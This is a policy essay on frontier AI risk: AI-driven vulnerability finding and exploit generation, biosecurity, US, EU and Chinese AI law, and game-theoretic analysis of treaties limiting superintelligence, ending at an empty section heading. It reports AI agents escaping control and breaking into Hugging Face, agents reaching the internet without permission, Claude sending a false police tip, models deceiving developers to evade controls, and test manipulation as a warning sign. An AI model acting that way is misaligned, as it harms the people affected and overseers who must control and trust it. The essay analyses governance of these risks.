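The web browser Firefox shows how much a skilled defender can do with an AI model that finds security flaws. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in it, 14 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, then got early access to the stronger Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with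 Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits its engineers' improved techniques for directing the models and filtering out false alarms, so a company without such engineers should expect smaller gains.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively". Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 90 of them. If the maker gets the model first and fixes all 90, an attacker who gets the same model six months later will find no unfixed flaws with it. If both get it on the same day, the attacker needs to find only one flaw that the maker has not yet fixed. The head start therefore matters more than the model's ability. But the next model may find some of the remaining 10, so the maker needs early access every time. Mathematical proofs of the kind Claude wrote for software libraries give longer-lasting protection, because they rule out a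 whole class of flaws however clever the attacker is.

A security fix protects users only once they install it, and it can also show attackers where the flaw was. Finding the flaw from the fix used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and the model produced 8 working attacks without human help. It produced another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Within months, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do something similar. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that it had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had sent them to users.

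Mozilla's optimism is justified for a browser that has a well-funded maker and updates itself, provided the updates go out fast. It is much less convincing for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, or for a small firm that delays updates because the last one broke its accounting software. AI helps defenders produce more fixes, but it also helps attackers find those who are slow to apply them.

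Defenders' head starts also vary widely in length. Axios reported in August that Z.ai would withhold the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and gave selected security partners access. That is better than nothing, and notable from a company that publishes its models, but few organisations can repair much in two weeks. Open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, which would give these organisations more time if they had access to the closed models.

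Publishing a model helps some defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes the critic Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are right about the organisations they have in mind, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

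Organisations that cannot keep up can still build resilience, the ability to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A hospital could keep offline copies of its records, practise working on paper for a day, and make sure that one stolen password does not open every system. It would need to protect the copies and test them regularly, because the activist in Anthropic's report had tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. These precautions work whether the attacker is a person or an escaped AI, and regardless of how the attacker got its model. They are dull and cost money every year, so a careless organisation is likely to skip them.

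### Why biological threats are harder to defend against

A software maker can send the same fix to a hundred million computers overnight, but protecting that many people from a new virus would take much longer. Even if AI could design a vaccine in days, trials, manufacture and vaccination would still take months, and a contagious virus would spread in the meantime. Six months' warning, which is enough to repair much of a browser, would do little to protect a population against an unknown disease.

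AI also reduces the expertise an attacker needs. AISI found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. In the institute's internal studies, novices using a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

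However, biological attackers face obstacles that hackers do not. They need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, each failed attempt takes time, and the pathogen may infect them first. Suppliers can check who is ordering dangerous genetic material, whereas a hacker can write a computer virus without ordering any supplies. Anthropic says its biology cases are not evidence that such threats are imminent. An attack is therefore less likely in biology than in computing, but could be far worse and much harder to reverse. Toxins fall in between, since they can kill but do not spread from person to person.

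Defenders gain more than attackers from the same AI when they get it first, can search their own systems thoroughly and can distribute a repair quickly. Makers of widely used software often meet all three conditions. Public health authorities can be confident of meeting only the first, so a short head start helps them less. They therefore have more reason to want AI's dangerous biological abilities restricted for years. They can also prepare for diseases they have not identified by improving ventilation, stockpiling masks and monitoring sewage for new viruses.

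Access to a dangerous capability is difficult to restrict for long if developers release models with open weights. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely the method works. Without such filtering, one company's checks on people who use its model for biology protect the public only until another developer releases the weights of a comparable model. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it did not cover open models at the time of The Next Web's report.

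## Whether national law can bind AI developers and governments

The White House framework for frontier models is voluntary, so developers can decline to join. A law can bind those developers too, but only if it has a trigger that determines whom it covers, a duty, an inspector who can check compliance, and a penalty for violations. Under food safety law, for example, opening a restaurant triggers a duty to keep meat cold. An inspector measures the fridge's temperature, so enforcement doesn't depend on owners reporting their own violations, and an owner whose fridge is too warm must pay a fine or close.

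### The rules in force and the bills before Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 created the voluntary framework (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace it with firmer rules.

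| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Inspector | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Government designates the model, by a classified process | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | Treasury, National Security Agency and cybersecurity agency | None in the order |
| US export controls | Commerce Department decision | Keep the model from foreigners | Commerce Department | Fines and prison |
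| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations in training; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | None; the state emergency office receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
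| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Advanced models | Undergo evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
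| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Get approval first | Independent verification organisations | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external use of an advanced model | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block release; liability to third parties |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public that could sway opinion | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service |

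SB 53 gives legal force to promises that companies had made voluntarily, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise as important as Anthropic's commitment to pause. Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, though the public has no right to see them.

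The European rules are stronger, since the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. The delay does not apply to the duties on the most capable models.

China's 2023 rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses only internally, although the most capable models first appear inside companies. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Standards that broad could cover internal models too, but they are still only planned.

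The American bills differ most in who inspects a model and when. MONITOR requires approval only before release, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. SAFE would have applied, because it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally. SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

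Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so by then anyone could probably download a model stronger than today's best public ones. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, which makes the delay less serious. SAFE is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer.

### Three ways to escape

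Careless developers escape the law mainly because nobody looks for incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The 15 days run from discovery, so the deadline never begins for a company that keeps no logs. Anthropic does keep logs, and it still took 72 days to find Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Requiring developers to monitor agents and keep records would close much of this gap, as would counting the 15 days from when a competent developer should have noticed the incident.

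A developer can evade these laws by staying just outside their definitions. It can stop training just short of 10^26 operations, keep its best model for internal use where a law covers only released ones, or decide that an incident fell slightly below the reporting threshold. It can also decide that the fine is cheaper than complying. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that California counts as large, a $1 million fine is about 17 hours' revenue. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth for any larger company. Liability for all the damage an agent causes, as SAFE proposes, would be even harder to treat as a business cost. Some employees usually know about evasion, so SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful than its fines.

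Developers can also weaken a law before it passes. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The Next Web reported that the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws. Lawmakers need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers.

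A government can put pressure on an offshore developer that sells access to its model by threatening to cut it off from customers. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Publishing the weights removes this leverage. A Californian can download a Chinese model without opening an account, and its developer may have no office or income in California. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A government could, for example, restrict the chips and rented servers that the largest models need, but not the home computers that run small ones.

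Even American developers of open-weight models may be hard to regulate. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. A new statute that clearly gave an agency this power would help, but publishers could still argue that the Constitution protects model weights as speech.

### What enforcement there has been

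The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 treats an incident as critical if a person is hurt because someone stole or altered a model's weights or because developers lost control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

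Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, considers the narrower approach a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm before an incident counted. That is a better rule, because a harmless break-in can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one.

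California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old concept that covers harm to the community at large, such as a factory's pollution of a river.

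OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the state wins, developers will have to be careful about how they test models and what they promise about safety, even where no AI law applies. The lawsuit may deter other companies, but it is far too slow to stop an agent. It came four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years.

The federal government has acted faster and with less law behind it. The June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and by 8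 July it had permission for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and the record so far consists of only one forced withdrawal and one request. Still, OpenAI had good reason not to refuse the request, because it had just seen a rival lose its best products. The centre also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

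The government has not published its standard for restricting AI models, so it is hard to judge whether it is restricting the right ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic matters that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with other governments. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A developer that wanted to comply would have to ask officials what they wanted, and officials could give a competitor a different answer.

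### Why compute thresholds lose their grip

Lawmakers like training compute as a trigger for legal duties because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A compute threshold also spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic is probably still covered, because "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reader replying to backslashN pointed out that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. But a new developer could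 now reach the frontier without crossing the threshold, and so without having to publish these reports.

Compute thresholds will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's, will remain useful for only about 15 months longer. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover universities and small firms. A compute threshold also misses abilities that a developer copies from a stronger model or gets by running many agents together for days.

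One alternative is to measure what a model has learned. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and can also be expressed as perplexity. A model that typically gives the right next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The limit would still apply if a more efficient training method reached the same loss with less computation.

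Kaplan, who welcomed the proposal, points out that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and then make the model much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, without changing the measured loss. Loss could supplement a threshold for the first stage of training, but companies could easily get around a law that relied on loss alone.

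Another option is to define a frontier model by comparison with the best models of the day. This definition doesn't need updating, but it stops covering a model once enough better ones appear. A model that could break into a power company's computer systems in June could still do so a year later, when the law no longer covered it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. This fits the events of 2026 better than the other triggers do, because the failures were in how companies tested and monitored their agents, whichever model was running. It would miss a small company that imitated a frontier model. Its coverage would also depend on how the law defines "large". A test based on revenue would miss Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would sell nothing until it had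 built a superintelligence, but a test based on spending would catch it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures that track the danger more closely: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would be useful to a regulator, but because the company produces the figures, they are poor triggers for legal requirements unless someone outside the company can check them.

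The best law would probably cover any company that spends heavily on AI development and let a regulator add others based on evidence such as compute use, test results or imitation of a covered model. The European Commission already has a similar power to designate models that fall below the compute threshold. Regulators could abuse such a power, as the secrecy of the American framework suggests, so it needs published criteria and a right of appeal.

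### When the government is the party to bind

Most of these rules bind companies but not the state. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the National Security Agency helps lead the voluntary framework. The agency protects government systems but also spies on foreign ones, partly by exploiting software flaws, so it has its own uses for a model that finds them. Tanner and colleagues note that the only purpose the order gives for the 30 days of early access is deciding whether a model is covered. The institute that houses CAISI, the government's testing body, has only a consultative role.

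Developers can use contracts to limit what a government does with their models, but governments can resist. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been fighting since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An elected government can fairly object to a company deciding how the country defends itself. But if the law exempts the agencies and companies may not set limits either, the people who order a dangerous military use may be the only ones able to stop it.

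A government that controls the release of AI models can also favour its allies with early access. The centre imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It presents no evidence that this has happened, though a secret framework might leave none. The centre wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model, with the possibility of a congressional override.

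The oversight of American nuclear weapons plants is a partial precedent for supervising secret AI programmes. The commission that licenses nuclear power stations has no authority over weapons plants, so in 1988 Congress created a separate safety board, whose staff have security clearances and can inspect the plants. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary has to respond to them publicly. A similar body could check whether an intelligence agency monitors its AI agents and keeps them on isolated machines, without publishing what the agents are for. A government determined to hide a programme could still keep the inspectors away from it.

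### Oversight without a slowdown

August thinks a pause is unlikely because stopping first would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. She proposes requiring developers to report incidents by a legal deadline, undergo independent audits, and register each frontier model before deploying it. None of these requirements would oblige anyone to slow down, so a country could adopt all three without waiting for its rivals.

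The case for the reporting deadline is very strong. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about the weakness in the Medicare portal, and the burden of reporting is small compared with the damage a known weakness can do. But if the deadline covered only serious incidents, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do, it would exclude near misses like the one August found at the university.

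A requirement to register models before deployment would not have covered the one that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to deploy it, so registration at the start of training would be better. The register should probably be confidential, since the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that developers who learn they are behind may take more risks.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the audits themselves. Each company will also choose its own auditor, so auditors may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

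METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a voluntary assessment can achieve. METR saw confidential evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, and METR disclosed the redactions, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A law could require auditors to give the full version to a regulator in confidence.

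The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a review requirement binds developers only to the extent that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and other capacity to carry out the reviews. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. It also thinks that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences.

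A more basic weakness of August's plan is that it gives no one the power to stop something dangerous that an auditor finds. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet without permission, and the tests continued. An outside auditor could have reported this, but the tests could have continued while officials read the report. Emergency halting orders like those in the SAFE AI Act would fill this gap, but would mean giving up the promise that nobody has to slow down. The orders would slow only a company in which inspectors had found a specific danger.

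## Whether states would keep an agreement to limit superintelligence

An emergency order to halt an AI project has no force abroad. If American inspectors shut down a dangerous project in California, a Chinese laboratory could continue a similar one, and American officials would know that when deciding whether to give the order. Limiting superintelligence everywhere would require an agreement between states, especially the United States and China. No higher authority could enforce the agreement, so it would last only while each government thought keeping it was better than breaking it.

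### When restraint is the better choice

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to each state, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 3 when they could both have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each state does best by making the promise and breaking it.

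Now suppose both governments believe that if either of them races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would lower each government's payoff by 20, whoever caused it. This lowers every expected payoff by 4, except the one for mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by restraining itself if B does the same, with a payoff of 6 instead of 4, but still does better by racing if B races, with −1 instead of −4. This is an assurance game, in which each state wants to restrain itself provided the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and each holds once both states expect it.

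Which game the governments are playing depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If they put that chance at *p*, racing alone is worth 8 − 20*p*, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint when *p* is above 10%. A higher *p* also reduces how much each government needs to trust its rival. Restraint is better by 20*p* − 2 if the rival holds back, and racing is better by 3 if the rival races, so restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is above 3/(20*p* + 1). That threshold is 60% at *p* = 20% and about 33% at *p* = 40%.

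Both governments have to believe the danger is real. If B thinks it is imaginary, B will act on the first table and race, and A will then race too, however frightened it is. A government might also believe that only its rival's project is dangerous, because it thinks its own engineers are more careful.

Martin and Kelly argue in the legal journal Just Security that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, 2026). That is right if both governments see something like the second table, but it's unclear whether they do. President Trump has said that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), which fits the first table. Chinese President Xi Jinping said in September that AI must always remain under human control, but this is weak evidence of what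 he believes, since a state that is behind in a race gains by slowing the leader.

A government that did not fear catastrophe could also be in the second game if it expected to gain less from being first. If AI transforms economies as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, being first may be worth much less than it is in the table. But a government that agreed with them might see little reason to negotiate limits.

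### When a promise holds

A state that has signed an agreement can still cheat. Let *g* be what it gains if nobody notices, *c* what it loses if caught, and *d* the chance that it is caught. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dc*,

and keeping the promise is worth 0 by comparison. The state does better to comply when *dc* is greater than (1 − *d*)*g*, which rearranges to

*d* > *g*/(*g* + *c*).

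With *g* = 10 and *c* = 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/50, or 20%. Inspectors could miss most violations and still deter a state that calculates this way.

| Gain from cheating (*g*) | Loss if caught (*c*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |

The lower rows show why states would find it hard to keep an agreement on superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would expect an enormous gain from breaking the agreement. It may also expect to lose little, because nobody could punish it once it had won. Other states would therefore have to detect a violation early enough to respond.

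Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow, once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues informally for the same condition. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and would settle for making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is in each side's interest.

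How long cheating takes also matters. If inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering a secret project in any year, they have a 23% chance of discovering it within five years, which is enough in the first row of the table. They have a 2.5% chance of discovering a project that needs only six months.

### Three arms-control treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, described the programme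 after defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and nobody had the right to inspect it. The likely penalty was also small, because a state could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, the lack of inspections both helped hide the Soviet programme and left Moscow without reassurance about the American one.

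The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. For two decades its inspectors mostly checked the sites and materials that states had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while running a large secret nuclear programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited regularly. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then obtained wider powers, in states that accept them, to visit undeclared places and take samples. Even so, foreign intelligence, not inspectors, exposed Libya's secret programme and the reactor Syria was building.

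Detecting a violation does not always stop it, as the case of North Korea shows. In 1992 the agency's chemical analysis indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Years of negotiations and sanctions followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its leaders evidently thought the bomb was worth the penalties.

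The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards explain only part of this, since American promises of defense also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build bombs. But producing the material for a bomb takes large, distinctive plants and usually years of work, which gives inspectors and spies time to notice.

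The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the most intrusive inspections of the three. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side could also visit other declared sites at short notice.

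These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The alleged violation came after inspections ended, which suggests that they had helped. But relations between the two countries had also become much worse, and inspectors might have missed a missile built at a factory they had no right to enter. The United States detected what it considered a violation without inspectors in Russia, but spent years failing to make Russia reverse it.

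### Where AI differs

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | INF missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | A laboratory | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A missile factory and flight tests | Many advanced chips and a lot of power |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Extensive | Some | Little | Extensive |
| Time needed | Months to years | Usually years | Years | Months |
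| International inspectors | None | Yes, with gaps | Yes, until 2001 | None |

AI resembles a nuclear programme in its hardware and a biological one in its software. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for three months. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, but an inspector inside would see the same machines whether they were being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. A state can also copy a finished model onto a few disks.

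The amount of hardware needed is also falling. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, about 150 chips could do in three years' time what now takes 32,000, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall like that. A limit on large clusters would therefore become outdated as quickly as the compute thresholds in national law, unless states also restricted research into better training methods, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

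Giving up a missile also costs a state nothing economically, whereas governments expect AI to bring growth, medicines and better defences against hackers. A broad limit on AI would therefore mean large losses even for a state that never wanted to cheat. That is a reason to restrict an agreement to the most dangerous developments, but states would then need technical means of distinguishing those developments from everything else.

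### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in Congress. No government has enacted such a ban.

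Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues for prohibiting a runaway to superintelligence. He says the ban has to be international because a developer can escape a local one by moving. He would regulate the powerful general systems that already exist, but not ban them. He thinks this is feasible because the only known way to build such systems takes huge amounts of computation, so in one sense it is easy not to build them. Large amounts of computing power, he writes, are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, like enriched uranium.

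Critics object that nobody can say exactly where advanced AI becomes superintelligence, and that a ban might drive research underground and delay useful inventions. The unclear boundary is a serious problem if the ban relies on Bostrom's definition, because a developer would learn that it had broken the law only after building the system. Lawmakers could instead ban particular activities that are easier to define, such as very large training runs or letting AI systems improve themselves without human direction. Developers would still look for ways around the wording, and the falling cost of training would be harder to address.

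### A conditional pause

Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on when to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development. The limits would take effect before a dangerous ability arrived, if warning signs indicated that it was coming faster than safeguards could keep up. These signs might include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sharp move towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, unusual increases in computing power, and ways of working that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

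An agreement that takes effect only if warning signs appear would require less of governments than a ban. The United States and China would not have to agree about censorship, privacy or the military uses of AI, because neither wants to lose control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. The agreement would also restrict them little if the warning signs never appeared. But it would be harder to enforce than a ban. Satellites can detect a data centre, but only the developer knows how much of its research AI agents are doing. When the threshold was reached, each government would be tempted to argue that it was still some way off. Wagman notes that evaluators working inside companies, which Amodei has proposed, would not by themselves tell the US government what China is doing.

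Some people who favour cooperation think a slowdown is unrealistic. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can still make the race safer, without the United States having to trust China, share its best models or slow its own work. For example, they could tell each other about accidents. This would help with escaped agents like those seen in 2026, but if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, the race could still end in disaster even if both states were well informed.

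### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and has since led Meta's superintelligence work. They argue that any state about to gain sole control of a superintelligence would endanger its rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to stop it. The rivals could spy on the project, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

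In the first payoff table, a threat of this kind makes racing alone less attractive even to a government that sees no risk of catastrophe. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, racing alone is worth 8 times the chance that the project survives. That is less than the 6 from mutual restraint if sabotage has more than a one in four chance of succeeding. The method's main attraction is that it requires no treaty and no trust.

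An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack has clearly happened, but it has to sabotage a rival's project before a superintelligence exists. It must act on incomplete intelligence about a project whose staff may not know how close they are. The threat has failed if the state acts too late, but if it acts too early, it has attacked a country that may have nuclear weapons and may only have been improving a chatbot.

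Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these dangers by making clear in advance how a dispute would escalate and by keeping large data centres away from cities. A threatened state could instead bury or disperse its data centres. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Sabotage may be a credible way to delay a large, visible project, but it would give both sides reasons to make their projects less visible. It would work better as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one.

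### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

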